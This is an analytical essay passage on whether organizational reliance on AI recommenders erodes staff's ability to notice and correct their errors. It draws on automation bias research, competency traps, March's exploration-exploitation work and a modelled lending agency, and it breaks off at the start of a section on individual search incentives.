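# Whether Reliance on AI Recommendations Erodes Organizations' Capacity to Correct Them

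## What an organization needs in order to correct an AI recommender

An AI recommender is a system that proposes, ranks or scores options for a decision that people formally still make. Examples include a shortlist of candidates for a recruiter, a probability of bleeding shown to a radiologist next to a head scan, and a risk score on a credit officer's file. These systems are part of a broader growth in business use of AI. The share of firms using AI of any kind rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by technology executive Tony Bader in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026).

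Organizations keep people involved in AI-assisted decisions partly to catch the recommender's mistakes. Whether those people catch them depends on the abilities they still have after several years of working with it. Reliance could erode their ability if they stop looking for other options, lose the skill to judge the recommended one, and never learn what became of the options they turned down. It could also strengthen that ability, because a recommender that handles routine cases well leaves staff more time for unusual ones and may suggest options that none of them would have thought of.

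A hypothetical public lending agency receives 10,000 applications a year from small businesses. An AI recommender advises approval or refusal on each, and it is wrong on 500 of them (5%). Its errors include advising approval for applicants who would default and refusal for applicants who would repay. Loan officers may override any recommendation.

### How much the organization delegates

The agency could give its officers different jobs. An officer could read the file, weigh the recommendation as one piece of advice and decide. Nothing would happen until the officer signed. Or every recommendation could take effect after two days unless an officer objected. Or all of them could take effect at once, and a small team could review a sample each month.

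Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such arrangements by what the human causes. A required signature is a gate, because no decision can be issued without it. A right to object is a switch: the process runs by itself, but a person can divert it. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to veto changes the kind of role the person has, since the decision can then be made without them. An older scale of automation levels treats that move as just one more step. The monthly review is further removed from the decision. It can change how the agency treats next month's applicants, but it does nothing for a trader whose refusal has already gone out.

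Requiring a person to approve every case is not always the safest arrangement. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it oversees nothing, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), case-by-case approval is the strongest and slowest form of control, but it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises, while watching for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. An officer at the lending agency who handles ten files a day sees a wrong recommendation about every other day, with some nineteen sound ones in between.

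### Noticing, diagnosing, finding an alternative, acting

The capacity to correct is an organization's ability to notice that a recommender is wrong, find out why, produce a better alternative and act on it. For example, the agency's recommender might recommend refusing market traders too often because it counts uneven monthly income as a sign of distress.

Somebody first has to notice that a recommendation is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat this as a problem of detecting a signal, in which the relevant information has to be available and the person has to spot it and read it correctly. An officer who sees only a score, with the trader's bank statements in another database, doesn't meet the first of these conditions.

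Diagnosis is harder, but finding out that the model misreads seasonal income could correct hundreds of files, whereas overriding one trader's refusal corrects only one. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) connects this to the organization theorists Argyris and Schön's distinction between correcting an action and revising the assumptions that produced it. Organizations often record what they learn from a failure as another prohibition or another class of cases to escalate, without asking whether the variables already in use can explain the failure. If they can, the agency should move a threshold; otherwise it needs a new variable, such as the season.

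The agency then needs a better approach, perhaps judging income over twelve months or letting repayments follow the trading year. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they count redesign among the interventions. It should be listed separately, though, because an agency that switches off a bad recommender without a replacement still has 10,000 applicants waiting.

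Finally, someone has to act, but the people who know about a problem often lack the power to fix it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the example of corporate AI-ethics staff, who may recognize a risk but have no decision rights and face personal consequences for raising it. A loan officer who has fully worked out what is happening with market traders may have no way to tell whoever maintains the model.

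### Why good decisions today are weak evidence of the capacity

Producing an alternative requires exploration, which organizations tend to neglect. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, the search for new options or methods, from exploitation, the use and refinement of those already known to work. A lender explores when it lends to thirty traders on the basis of yearly cash flow to see what happens, and exploits when it runs its existing scorecard faster. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to another part of the organization, so an organization that learns from feedback drifts toward exploitation. At the extreme, it falls into a competency trap, in which its skill with an inferior method makes a better one seem not worth trying.

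An organization can lose the ability to correct its recommender without its results getting worse. Two lending agencies might both make 500 errors a year, though only one has officers who could assess a trader from scratch. Their results would look the same until a recession made the recommender wrong on 1,500 files. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that firms that replace staff with AI may maintain throughput while losing the ability to diagnose new failures and recover from them.

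Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, puts the same idea into a mathematical model. Adaptive capacity $z$ is a stock between 0 and 1, which exploration $s$ builds up and routine work runs down. AI assistance $a$ changes the amount of exploration, $s = s_0 - \alpha a$, and the stock follows

$$\dot{z} = \eta\, s\, z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho\,(1-s)\,z.$$

The first term is learning through exploration, at a rate $\eta$, and the second is decay, at a rate $\rho$. An exponent $\gamma$ above 1 means that capacity grows more easily where some already exists, because mentors and working routines are in place. With Battu's illustrative values ($\eta=4$, $\rho=1$, $\gamma=2$, $s_0=0.85$, $\alpha=0.6$), capacity can hold at about 0.95 without AI and about 0.71 when assistance is at half its maximum. When assistance exceeds roughly 0.58 of its maximum, capacity cannot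 hold at any positive level and falls toward zero, though output on familiar tasks can rise during the decline.

The cliff comes from the assumption about $\gamma$; with an exponent between 0 and 1, recovery is smooth. Battu also stresses that capacity can stay low after the AI is removed, but with these values that happens only if capacity has first fallen below about 0.05, which is close to total loss. These results also depend on the sign of $\alpha$. If the AI asks users for their own diagnosis first, or gives them competing hypotheses to test, $\alpha$ can be negative, and more AI then increases capacity. The model shows that performance and capacity can diverge, but it includes no data on how often they do.

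### Authority and trust

The right to override is also a poor guide to whether staff can correct a recommender. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a rule-based tool that recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the UK information regulator's ruling on a freedom-of-information complaint, the Home Office says that staff may accept or reject each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject wrong ones, and that it sets no targets for either. This policy gives caseworkers wide formal authority, but it doesn't show whether they have the information to recognize a bad recommendation or the time to check it. Gaube and colleagues list authority as one of several conditions for intervening, along with skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others.

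The recommender may also have shaped the judgment that is supposed to check it. Bader argues that by the time a person approves a recommendation, the system has already settled what deserves attention and which option comes first. Baum and Laux describe a deeper influence, in which a clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that their sense of which cases are dangerous comes from it. The clinician can still override an alert, but has less of the independent judgment that oversight depends on.

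An organization may be able to correct a recommender and still not do so. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems that do AI research, distinguishes between the oversight an organization could carry out, the oversight it achieves, and the oversight it needs. The lending agency, for example, could employ excellent officers but give them only four minutes to review each file.

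Trust raises a separate problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, cites a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who call it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers errors of omission, as when an officer misses a forged payslip because the recommender didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when the officer refuses a sound trader because the recommender recommended refusal.

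In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no support. Incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, so people made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with AI help. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, and also when they thought well of AI.

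More distrust would not obviously help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Suppose officers at the lending agency override 490 recommendations a year. Skilled officers might correct 300 errors and overturn 190 sound recommendations, reducing wrong decisions from 500 to 390. Officers who are merely suspicious, and pick their 490 at random, would correct about 25 errors and create about 465, raising the total to about 940. Both groups have the same authority and override equally often, so the difference comes from how well they identify errors.

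### The argument, and what would refute it

The case that reliance erodes the capacity to correct runs as follows.

1. Reliance on a recommender replaces the organization's own search.
2. Fewer kinds of alternatives reach the decision.
3. Staff lose the skill to judge a recommendation, or never gain it.
4. The outcomes of rejected options go unrecorded.
5. Correction needs all of these: search, a range of alternatives, skill and evidence.
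6. Formal oversight does not make up for their loss.

Weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight and, over time, accountability across whole institutions, but this is still a hypothesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the possibility, but calls such effects "highly speculative" and notes that methods to measure them are lacking.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, that correction needs all four ingredients. If that is true, losing any one of them prevents correction, so the argument would hold even if any three of the first four premises were refuted. But if one ingredient can make up for another, as good records might for thin expertise, an organization could lose one or two and still correct its recommender.

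Premise 1 is false if organizations with a recommender search at least as much as they did before. Battu suggests counting attempted solutions, discarded drafts and competing hypotheses, and giving teams the same AI through two interfaces, one that answers immediately and one that prompts the team for a diagnosis first. If the teams with immediate answers search no less, the premise is false. If only those teams search less, the problem is the interface rather than reliance itself.

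Premise 2 could fail even where premise 1 holds, because a recommender might bring in more varied options than the staff ever found. It would be refuted if the range of options at the moment of choice were at least as wide as before. A simulation by March, in which 50 people learn from a shared organizational code and the code learns from them, gives one reason to care about that range. The organization ended up knowing most when the code learned fast and the people adopted it slowly, since the code could learn only from people who deviated from it. Sirkka Jarvenpaa, a professor of information management interviewed in Texas McCombs' *Being Smart About Smart Tech*, makes a related practical point, that an AI answer doesn't show what is missing from it and that groups find this out by discussion and by playing devil's advocate.

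Switching the recommender off would test premise 3. The premise is wrong if officers who have used it for years decide as well without it as they once did, and recruits who trained with it do as well as recruits who trained without it. Battu proposes a stricter test, in which groups reach the same current level of AI use through different histories. If only the current level predicts how they handle new problems, there is no hidden stock of skill to lose.

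Long before AI, lenders knew little about the people they refused, so premise 4 supports the argument only if reliance on AI makes this worse. It might, if a single consistent rule replaces loan officers who used to disagree, because applicants of a type the rule rejects would then never get a loan. Premise 4 would not apply to an agency that approved a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and tracked their repayment.

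Even one organization that corrected its recommender while lacking one of the four ingredients would be evidence against premise 5. This would most likely happen through outside help, since Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to spread across several organizations. For example, an auditor or the vendor might find the problem with market traders before any officer did. A defender of the argument could reply that the capacity has then moved elsewhere, and that the auditor also needs search, skill and evidence.

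Premise 6 matters because governments rely on human review as a safeguard, and in some places the law requires it. In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, research analyst Emily Froude (2026) says the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classing AI tools as high-risk on the ground that a human reviews their output, and calls this a fallacy. A British parliamentary committee similarly found in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, as Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop*. Crick adds that the reviewer needs practical power to act in the time available. These are judgments, but premise 6 can be tested. The lending agency could plant 50 known errors among the files of officers who have full override rights but no longer search for alternatives, practice without AI help or see what happened to refused applicants.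 If they caught as many errors as officers who still did all three, premise 6 would be wrong.

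## Competency traps and why success discourages trying other methods

Once a lending agency knows that its recommender misjudges market traders, it has to try another way of judging them. Its first attempts will probably go worse than its usual method, and the better it has become at that method, the bigger the drop will look. Organization theorists described this problem decades before AI recommenders came into use. It could explain why an organization with capable staff and full authority leaves a known fault uncorrected.

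### How practice with one method raises the price of another

Levitt and March (1988) observe in *Organizational Learning* that an organization learns which procedure to use while also learning to use each procedure well. For example, a firm chooses between software systems while its staff get better at using the one they have. The results from each system therefore depend on both its quality and how much practice staff have had with it. A competency trap can arise when good results with an inferior procedure lead the organization to use it more, leaving it with too little practice in a better procedure to get good results from it.

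The effect of practice can be large. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s, which Levitt and March review, found that the labor cost of the $n$th airframe roughly followed

$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a},$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first airframe and $a$ is a constant. If $a$ is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. The first few doublings come quickly and later ones take years, so an established method improves slowly while a new one starts badly and improves fast.

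Suppose the agency judges traders by monthly income but could judge them by yearly cash flow instead. The monthly method now yields 70 units of value per round of loans, and its yield rises by 1 with each round, up to 80. The yearly method would start at 50 and rise by 5 with each round, up to 100.

| Round after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly method | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
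| Monthly method, if the agency switches now | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 76 |
| Monthly method, if it switches ten rounds later | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Switching now creates a total shortfall of 20 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 60 before the yearly method catches up. Switching ten rounds later creates a shortfall of 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 105. Although the yearly method has not become any worse, success with the monthly method has increased the shortfall from switching by three quarters.

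Both switches would eventually leave the agency better off. The early one makes up its initial losses after 11 rounds and the late one after 14, and after that the agency gains 20 a round. But the agency could misjudge them by looking only at early results. A six-round pilot that starts now ends with the two methods level at 75, which might persuade a manager to carry on. If the same pilot starts ten rounds later, it ends with the yearly method still 5 behind.

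Levitt and March expect an old method to give way when the alternative has much more potential. They also think fast learning can either help or hinder the switch. Improving quickly at the new method helps. If the yearly method gained 10 a round instead of 5, the agency would lose 33 by switching now and 60 by switching later. Learning quickly which method to choose is riskier, because an agency that compares results after every round would drop the yearly method after the first, when it was 20 behind, and never reach the later rounds in the table.

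### What successful organizations overlook

Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that organizations that learn from experience tend to overlook the long run, distant places and failures. They treat the competency trap as one result of this short-sightedness.

Refining a familiar method brings benefits soon, but it hurts an organization in the long run because skills for other methods decay unnoticed. Ford, for example, became very efficient at making the Model T, and then had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

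Levinthal and March use "distant places" to mean effects beyond the organization or unit that does the learning. Others can copy the successes of whoever explores without bearing the losses from the failures. If every lender waits for a competitor to test yearly cash flow for this reason, none of them will test it.

Competence itself leads people to neglect failures. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often, so they have less evidence of what could go wrong. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety engineers, who will probably never see a major accident and so are likely to overrate their ability to prevent one. Promotion adds to the problem because organizations promote people who have succeeded, some of them through luck. A lending agency whose recommender has worked through several good years has few failures to learn from, and the managers it promoted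 in those years may have seen fewer than most.

Levinthal and March suggest that a rapid rise in targets can break the trap. Raising the target to 90 gives an agency that was content with 80 a reason to look for another method, because the monthly method can never reach 90.

### When staying with the old method is right

Skill with a single method is an advantage if that method has the most potential. If the yearly method could never rise above 75, the agency's growing skill with monthly income would be sensible specialization. But the early results would look the same whether or not the yearly method had that limit, and the agency could find out only by trying it further.

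Keeping a method can be right even when another is known to be better. Suppose the program for traders will close after 22 more rounds. Switching now would gain 220, but switching after ten rounds, with only 12 left, would lose 35. The agency should then keep the monthly method, although it is in this position only because it failed to switch earlier. An outsider who sees a worse method in use therefore cannot conclude that the current managers are making a mistake.

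Uncertainty about new methods strengthens the case for keeping the old one. Levinthal and March point out that most new ideas are bad and that even good ones tend to perform poorly at first. Suppose the agency has 50 rounds ahead of it and its old method has reached 80. A good candidate gains 725 over those rounds, while a bad one stays at 50 and loses 180 before the agency gives up after six rounds. Trying a new method is then worthwhile only if more than about one candidate in five is good. An organization that keeps replacing new methods before they have had time to work falls into what Levinthal and March call the failure trap. Kim and McIntosh, in *The Faster, The Better*, reach a similar conclusion from the deregulation of American trucking, where changing strategy was not enough to ensure survival and hasty change could hurt performance.

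### Lock-in and core rigidities

Technological lock-in also keeps inferior methods in use, but it works through other people's choices. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Adopters have different preferences and arrive one at a time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an explanation of the mathematics, describes how after some point every newcomer chooses the same technology, even those who would naturally have preferred the other. Early chance events can decide which technology wins. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A single railway therefore cannot escape lock-in by practicing with a different gauge.

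Leonard-Barton (1992) introduced the term core rigidity for the way a firm's established strengths, or core capabilities, can also hinder new products. According to AcaWiki's summary of that work, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, Leonard-Barton located these capabilities in technical systems, skills, managerial systems and values. The concept is broader than a competency trap because it includes managerial systems and values. For example, a bank might resist a new way of judging loans because its most respected people built their careers on the old one.

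To help tell these conditions apart, suppose the agency's staff received free training in the yearly method until they could reach 100. If a competency trap were the only obstacle, the agency would now switch. A locked-in agency would keep the old method because its partner banks exchange data in the old format, and an agency with a core rigidity might keep it because it carries prestige. Real cases mix these conditions, and the literature doesn't always separate them. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as familiar examples of competency traps, though both depend heavily on what everyone else uses.

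### Tests before AI

Deregulation was a useful test because it made old strategies less effective at a known date. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) followed 25 American airlines and 125 trucking firms from roughly five years before deregulation to roughly five years after. It measured past success by return on sales compared with the industry median, and persistence by how little seven financial and operating ratios varied afterwards.

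More successful firms persisted more. After controlling for size, market diversity and a change of chief executive, one extra standard deviation of past success went with 0.83 standard deviations more persistence among airlines and 0.24 among trucking firms. Persistence went with worsening performance, strongly among airlines (a coefficient of −0.82) and weakly among trucking firms (−0.13, at borderline significance).

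The airline result rests on only 25 firms, and in trucking the model explains just 7% of the variation in how performance changed. The regressions in the second step, which explain the fall in performance, also do not control for past performance, so part of the fall may just be firms returning to normal after unusually good years.

Audia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 168 students each managed a simulated cellular phone company. For eight periods the winning strategy was to expand, especially by steadily increasing spending on advertising and sales staff. Deregulation and slower growth then made price cuts and alliances more effective. Participants with more early success kept more closely to the old strategy (coefficient 0.40), and those who did so saw their profits fall further (−0.74).

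Participants generally noticed that the regulator had changed the industry, with average agreement of 5.31 on a seven-point scale, but noticing the change was not correlated with persistence. The more successful participants sought no less information overall, but they bought slightly less of it from executives who had questioned their judgment in the past.

The experiment also has a weakness. To create different levels of success, Audia and colleagues gave some participants detailed tips about effective strategies. These participants may have persisted partly because they had been told what to do, and not only because it had worked. This makes the experiment a less clean test of how success affects persistence, but perhaps closer to the situation of people who have spent years following a recommender.

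Hotel records cover much longer periods. *Opportunity and Constraint* (Ingram and Baum, 1997) found that American hotel chains benefited from their own experience at first but suffered from it in the long run, with a weaker effect on generalists than on specialists. *Survival-Enhancing Learning in the Manhattan Hotel Industry, 1898--1980* (Baum and Ingram, 1998) found that experience also lowered individual hotels' risk of failure at first and later raised it. That study covered 558 hotels, according to *Study of Manhattan Hotel Industry Shows Entrepreneurs & Chains Have Edge* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. New hotels made good use of what the industry knew when they opened but largely failed to adopt later advances. Some of these hotels may have failed because they had unsuitable rooms that were expensive to rebuild, whatever their managers had learned.

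In the disk-drive industry, more experienced firms were quicker to enter new markets, the opposite of what we would expect if experience bred inertia. King and Tucci, in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), studied 174 organizations between 1976 and 1995, as the market moved from 14-inch drives to 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch ones. One standard deviation more experience in making and selling drives multiplied the odds of entering a new market in a given year by about 1.9. King and Tucci infer that managers entered because their experience was worth more in the new market.

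These results may differ because some firms could reuse more of their old skill than others. A firm that could make and sell 8-inch drives already knew much of what it needed for 5.25-inch ones, so its new method didn't start at 50. An airline that had competed on service while prices were regulated had less skill it could use in a price war. Whether an organization is trapped also depends on how well it would have done with the method it didn't try. King and Tucci estimated this with a statistical model and found that entering a new market generally raised a firm's sales. But higher sales don't always mean higher profits, so the estimate doesn't show that the firms that stayed out made a mistake.

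Success may also encourage organizations to change. *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* proposes that managers of firms that have survived long competition overrate their ability to change, and so are especially inclined to move in new directions. Such moves are especially dangerous for these firms because they are so well adapted to the old setting.

### The trap with an AI recommender

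An AI recommender can keep an organization in an old method through the model itself and through the people who work with it.

If the lending agency trains a model on ten years of its officers' decisions, the model will give applicants with uneven monthly income lower scores because the officers did. It will apply the agency's old method faster and more consistently. Suppose this raises the ceiling of the monthly method from 80 to 85 and leaves the yearly method's ceiling unchanged. The loss from switching then rises from 105 to 140, even though nobody at the agency has learned anything. Training the model on repayments instead of past decisions would weaken this effect, but the agency has repayment records only for the applicants it approved.

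The agency's staff also become skilled at working with that model. Officers learn which scores to double-check, supervisors tune the thresholds, and the agency revises the application form to collect the information the model needs. These adaptations make the current model more productive, but some would be useless with another.

Some of the skill officers gain in correcting a model's scores also hides its faults. Levinthal and March argue that learning at one level of an organization substitutes for learning at another. They describe a defense manufacturer that responds to a shrinking American military budget by selling the same products abroad, which eases the pressure to consider making something else. Similarly, when an officer learns to add a few points to every market trader's score, the traders get fairer decisions and the agency's results hold up, so whoever could replace the model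 sees no reason to. Good case-by-case oversight may therefore delay correction of the model itself, unless the agency collects the overrides and looks for a pattern in them.

### Does a replaceable model weaken the trap?

There is a good argument that AI recommenders make competency traps easier to avoid. Ford had to stop production to change car models, but a lending agency can train a new recommender on stored files before it decides any cases. The agency can then run the new recommender alongside the old one on live applications, without acting on its advice, and compare the two. The new recommender's early mistakes therefore don't have to result in bad loans. Levitt and March's reasoning supports this, since fast learning within a new method lowers the risk of a trap.

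Knowledge about how to work with AI may also become easier to move between models. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo wrote institutional knowledge for software development into 87 "skills", packages of instructions for AI agents based on a portable open standard. Each skill sets out a task and the procedure, tools and rules that apply to it. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey did not cover changing models, but an organization that keeps such knowledge in portable files should lose less of it when it makes that change.

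How much training the model in advance helps depends on where the early losses come from. After ten more rounds, the yearly method in the example starts 30 points behind. If 20 of those points come from an immature model and 10 from officers who are new to the method, advance training reduces the total loss from switching from 105 points to 15. If 10 come from the model and 20 from the officers, the loss falls only to 50.

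These savings assume that the new model uses the new method, and it may not. A model retrained on the same decisions will probably repeat the same practice, perhaps more accurately. Portable instructions can also preserve the old practice. If the agency's instructions tell an agent to average a trader's monthly income and flag large swings, every new model will receive that procedure. Being able to replace models easily therefore weakens the trap when the model is at fault, but does much less when the fault lies in the practice the model copies.

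Cheap upgrades could even make the trap harder to escape, because an organization may refine one technology instead of recognizing a better one. Suppose a new model improves the monthly method again, from 85 to 90, but still doesn't improve the yearly one. Trying the yearly method would now mean giving up 180, and its eventual advantage would be only 10 a round. The switch would take 28 rounds to break even, compared with 11 at the start.

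## Crowding out, when recommendations replace an organization's own search

Crowding out is a fall in an organization's own exploration caused by reliance on something that makes exploitation easier. It can leave the organization with no other method to switch to, whereas a competency trap discourages it from switching. If officers at the lending agency stop testing new ways to judge market traders because the recommender applies the usual method in seconds, the recommender has crowded out their search, but not if they stop because the agency cut its research budget that year.

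### Telling crowding out from coincidence

Suppose the officers ran 40 small trials of new methods each year before the agency adopted the recommender and 25 each year afterwards. A similar agency without a recommender went from 40 to 30 over the same period, because the government cut both agencies' funding. The comparison suggests that the recommender accounts for about 5 of the 15 lost trials. Introducing the recommender in randomly chosen branches would give better evidence. Comparing officers who follow it closely with officers who don't would be less reliable than comparing the two agencies, because people with little interest in trying new methods may also be the most willing to accept advice.

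Exploration can also shrink as a share of the work even if the total amount doesn't. If an agency goes from 40 trials among 10,000 applications to 60 among 20,000, it explores more, but the share falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

The main pre-AI precedent has both weaknesses. It concerns process management, in which a firm documents its routines, streamlines them and holds staff to the improved version. Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, followed the photography and paint industries over 20 years. They measured process management by certification under ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards, and innovation by patents. More process management was associated with an increase in both the number and the share of innovations that built on what a firm already knew. They concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration.

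However, exploitation's share can grow while the amount of exploration stays the same, and a maturing technology could lead managers both to seek certification and to file patents closer to their firm's existing work. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Like process management, a recommender speeds up the standard way of working and reduces variation among staff. But unlike a procedure manual, it can sometimes propose an option that nobody has thought of.

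### Why fast conformity lowers final knowledge

March's simulation of 50 people and a shared organizational code suggests why following a good guide too readily could hurt an organization.

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. On each fact, every person starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The code starts at 0 on everything.
2. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability $p_1$.
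3. The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on a fact, it moves to their view with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. With $p_2 = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, that probability is 87.5%.
4. The process repeats until everyone agrees with the code. After that, nothing changes.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code copies better-informed people and others then copy the code. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and 20 people are right. If $p_1$ is 0.9, on average 10% of them still hold the correct belief after one period and 1%, or 0.2 people, after two. If $p_1$ is 0.1, about 16 people still hold it after two periods, and the code can learn from them. Fast conformity makes each person better informed at first, because the code is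 usually more accurate than the average person. But it also removes the disagreement that could have corrected the code, so everyone ends up sharing its remaining mistakes.

Agreement does more damage when the world changes. March let each fact flip with a probability of 2% per period. If everyone has converged on beliefs that are right about 27 of the 30 facts, the expected number of correct beliefs falls to about 21 after 17 periods and keeps falling toward 15, the result of guessing. Replacing 10% of the people each period with newcomers who held random beliefs prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some held correct beliefs that could fix errors in the code.

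If the lending agency retrains its recommender on officers' decisions, the recommender resembles March's code. Officers who quickly adopt its assessment of market traders stop making the decisions that could correct it. The real situation could be worse than the simulation, because March's code learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, while a model trained on all decisions also learns from officers with poor judgment. It could also be better, because a recommender trained on repayments learns from real outcomes, which March's code never does.

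### Adding machines that learn

A machine that learns for itself could supply the disagreement that people no longer provide. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) reports simulations by Sturm and colleagues of organizations in which both people and machine-learning systems contribute knowledge. The systems helped the organizations pursue unusual ideas, which reduced their need for people to explore.

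People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but under some conditions they helped less or did harm. March's reasoning suggests this could happen because people who adjust a system until it agrees with them lose a source of different ideas. Relying on the machines' knowledge could also help in turbulent environments, provided the organization invested heavily in setting up the systems and coordinated them well with its staff.

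These results show that human exploration can fall while the organization as a whole explores as much as before. That is good news for an agency that wants new products, but less reassuring for one that wants to catch its recommender's mistakes, because a recommender that misreads uneven income is a poor source of ideas for correcting that error. A second model with different data or officers who still experiment might help.

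Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, are more pessimistic. They argue that people develop varied ways of working by engaging with their surroundings and reasoning about them, whereas machine learning relies on statistical analysis. Replacing human decisions therefore risks leaving an organization with fewer distinct routines and less knowledge of why each works and where it applies. Suppose one branch of the lending agency judges traders by visiting their stalls, another by asking their suppliers and a third by yearly cash flow. Using a single model for all three would end this unplanned comparison of methods, and within a few years nobody might remember why the second branch trusted suppliers.

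Balasubramanian and colleagues expect this to worsen the short-sightedness that Levinthal and March described, though they say circumstances can weaken or strengthen the effect. Their argument is theoretical and depends on how the organization introduces the model. The agency could give each branch a model trained on that branch's own method and compare the results, which would preserve the variety and make it easier to study.

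### When a gradual decline becomes a collapse

If reliance does reduce exploration, the loss might be proportionate and easy to reverse, or it might not. In Battu's model, adaptive capacity $z$ holds steady where learning through exploration $s$ balances decay. With $\gamma = 2$, this happens at zero or where

$$z(1-z) = \frac{\rho\,(1-s)}{\eta\, s}.$$

With Battu's illustrative values ($\eta = 4$, $\rho = 1$), $s$ is 0.55 when AI use is at half its maximum, and the right-hand side is 0.45/2.2, or about 0.205. Two levels of capacity satisfy the equation, 0.71 and 0.29. An organization that starts above 0.29 moves toward 0.71, and one that starts below 0.29 falls toward zero.

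| AI use ($a$) | Exploration ($s$) | Level at which capacity can hold | Level below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AI use therefore lowers capacity and raises the minimum needed to sustain it. At half intensity, capacity has fallen by only a quarter, but its margin above the point of collapse has shrunk by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.43. The left-hand side of the equation cannot exceed 0.25, so no positive level of capacity can last once exploration drops below 0.5.

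Withdrawing the AI restores the conditions in the first row of the table, but an organization whose capacity has already fallen below 0.05 keeps declining because it has too little left to rebuild from. Battu calls this hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the organization's history as well as its current conditions.

With these values, permanent loss takes a long time. One unit of time is the period in which an organization that never explored would lose 63% of its capacity. At full AI use, capacity takes about five units to fall from 0.95 to the threshold. If a unit is two years, the organization has about a decade to notice. Slow recovery is more likely than no recovery. Capacity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 3.9 units at full AI use and takes about 5.7 units to return to 0.9 after the AI is withdrawn.

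Both the collapse and the failure to recover depend on the assumption that $\gamma$ exceeds 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, full AI use would reduce capacity to about 0.48, and withdrawing the AI would bring it back to 0.96. Either assumption could fit a lending agency. An agency that has lost all its experienced officers may struggle to train new ones, but it could also hire some from another lender.

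Even a partial loss could matter when the agency needs a very different method. In Battu's model, the rate at which an organization escapes an outdated routine is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{B}{z}\right),$$

where $B$ stands for the height of the barrier, such as retraining costs, relative to how widely the organization experiments. If $B$ is 2, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 halves the rate of escape. If $B$ is 5, the same fall cuts it by 83%. An organization could go on adjusting its thresholds competently for years and still be far less able to replace the method behind them.

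Performance can rise and then decline for reasons other than crowding out. McCombs School of Business' *AI* describes a simulation by Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis in which AI multiplied a software team's productivity by 12.5. Performance began to fall after six months, and three years later it was 75% below its peak, though still three times its starting level. It fell mainly because team members became so specialized that they lost a shared understanding of the project. An organization that responded to such a decline by asking for more experiments would not be addressing its main cause.

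### Why individuals may search less than the organization needs

An officer who accepts a recommendation saves time immediately, while much of the benefit of looking for another explanation would go to colleagues and future applicants. In Battu's analysis, this gap between private and shared benefits leads to excessive AI use. A study of how people copy each other shows how severe the problem can become.

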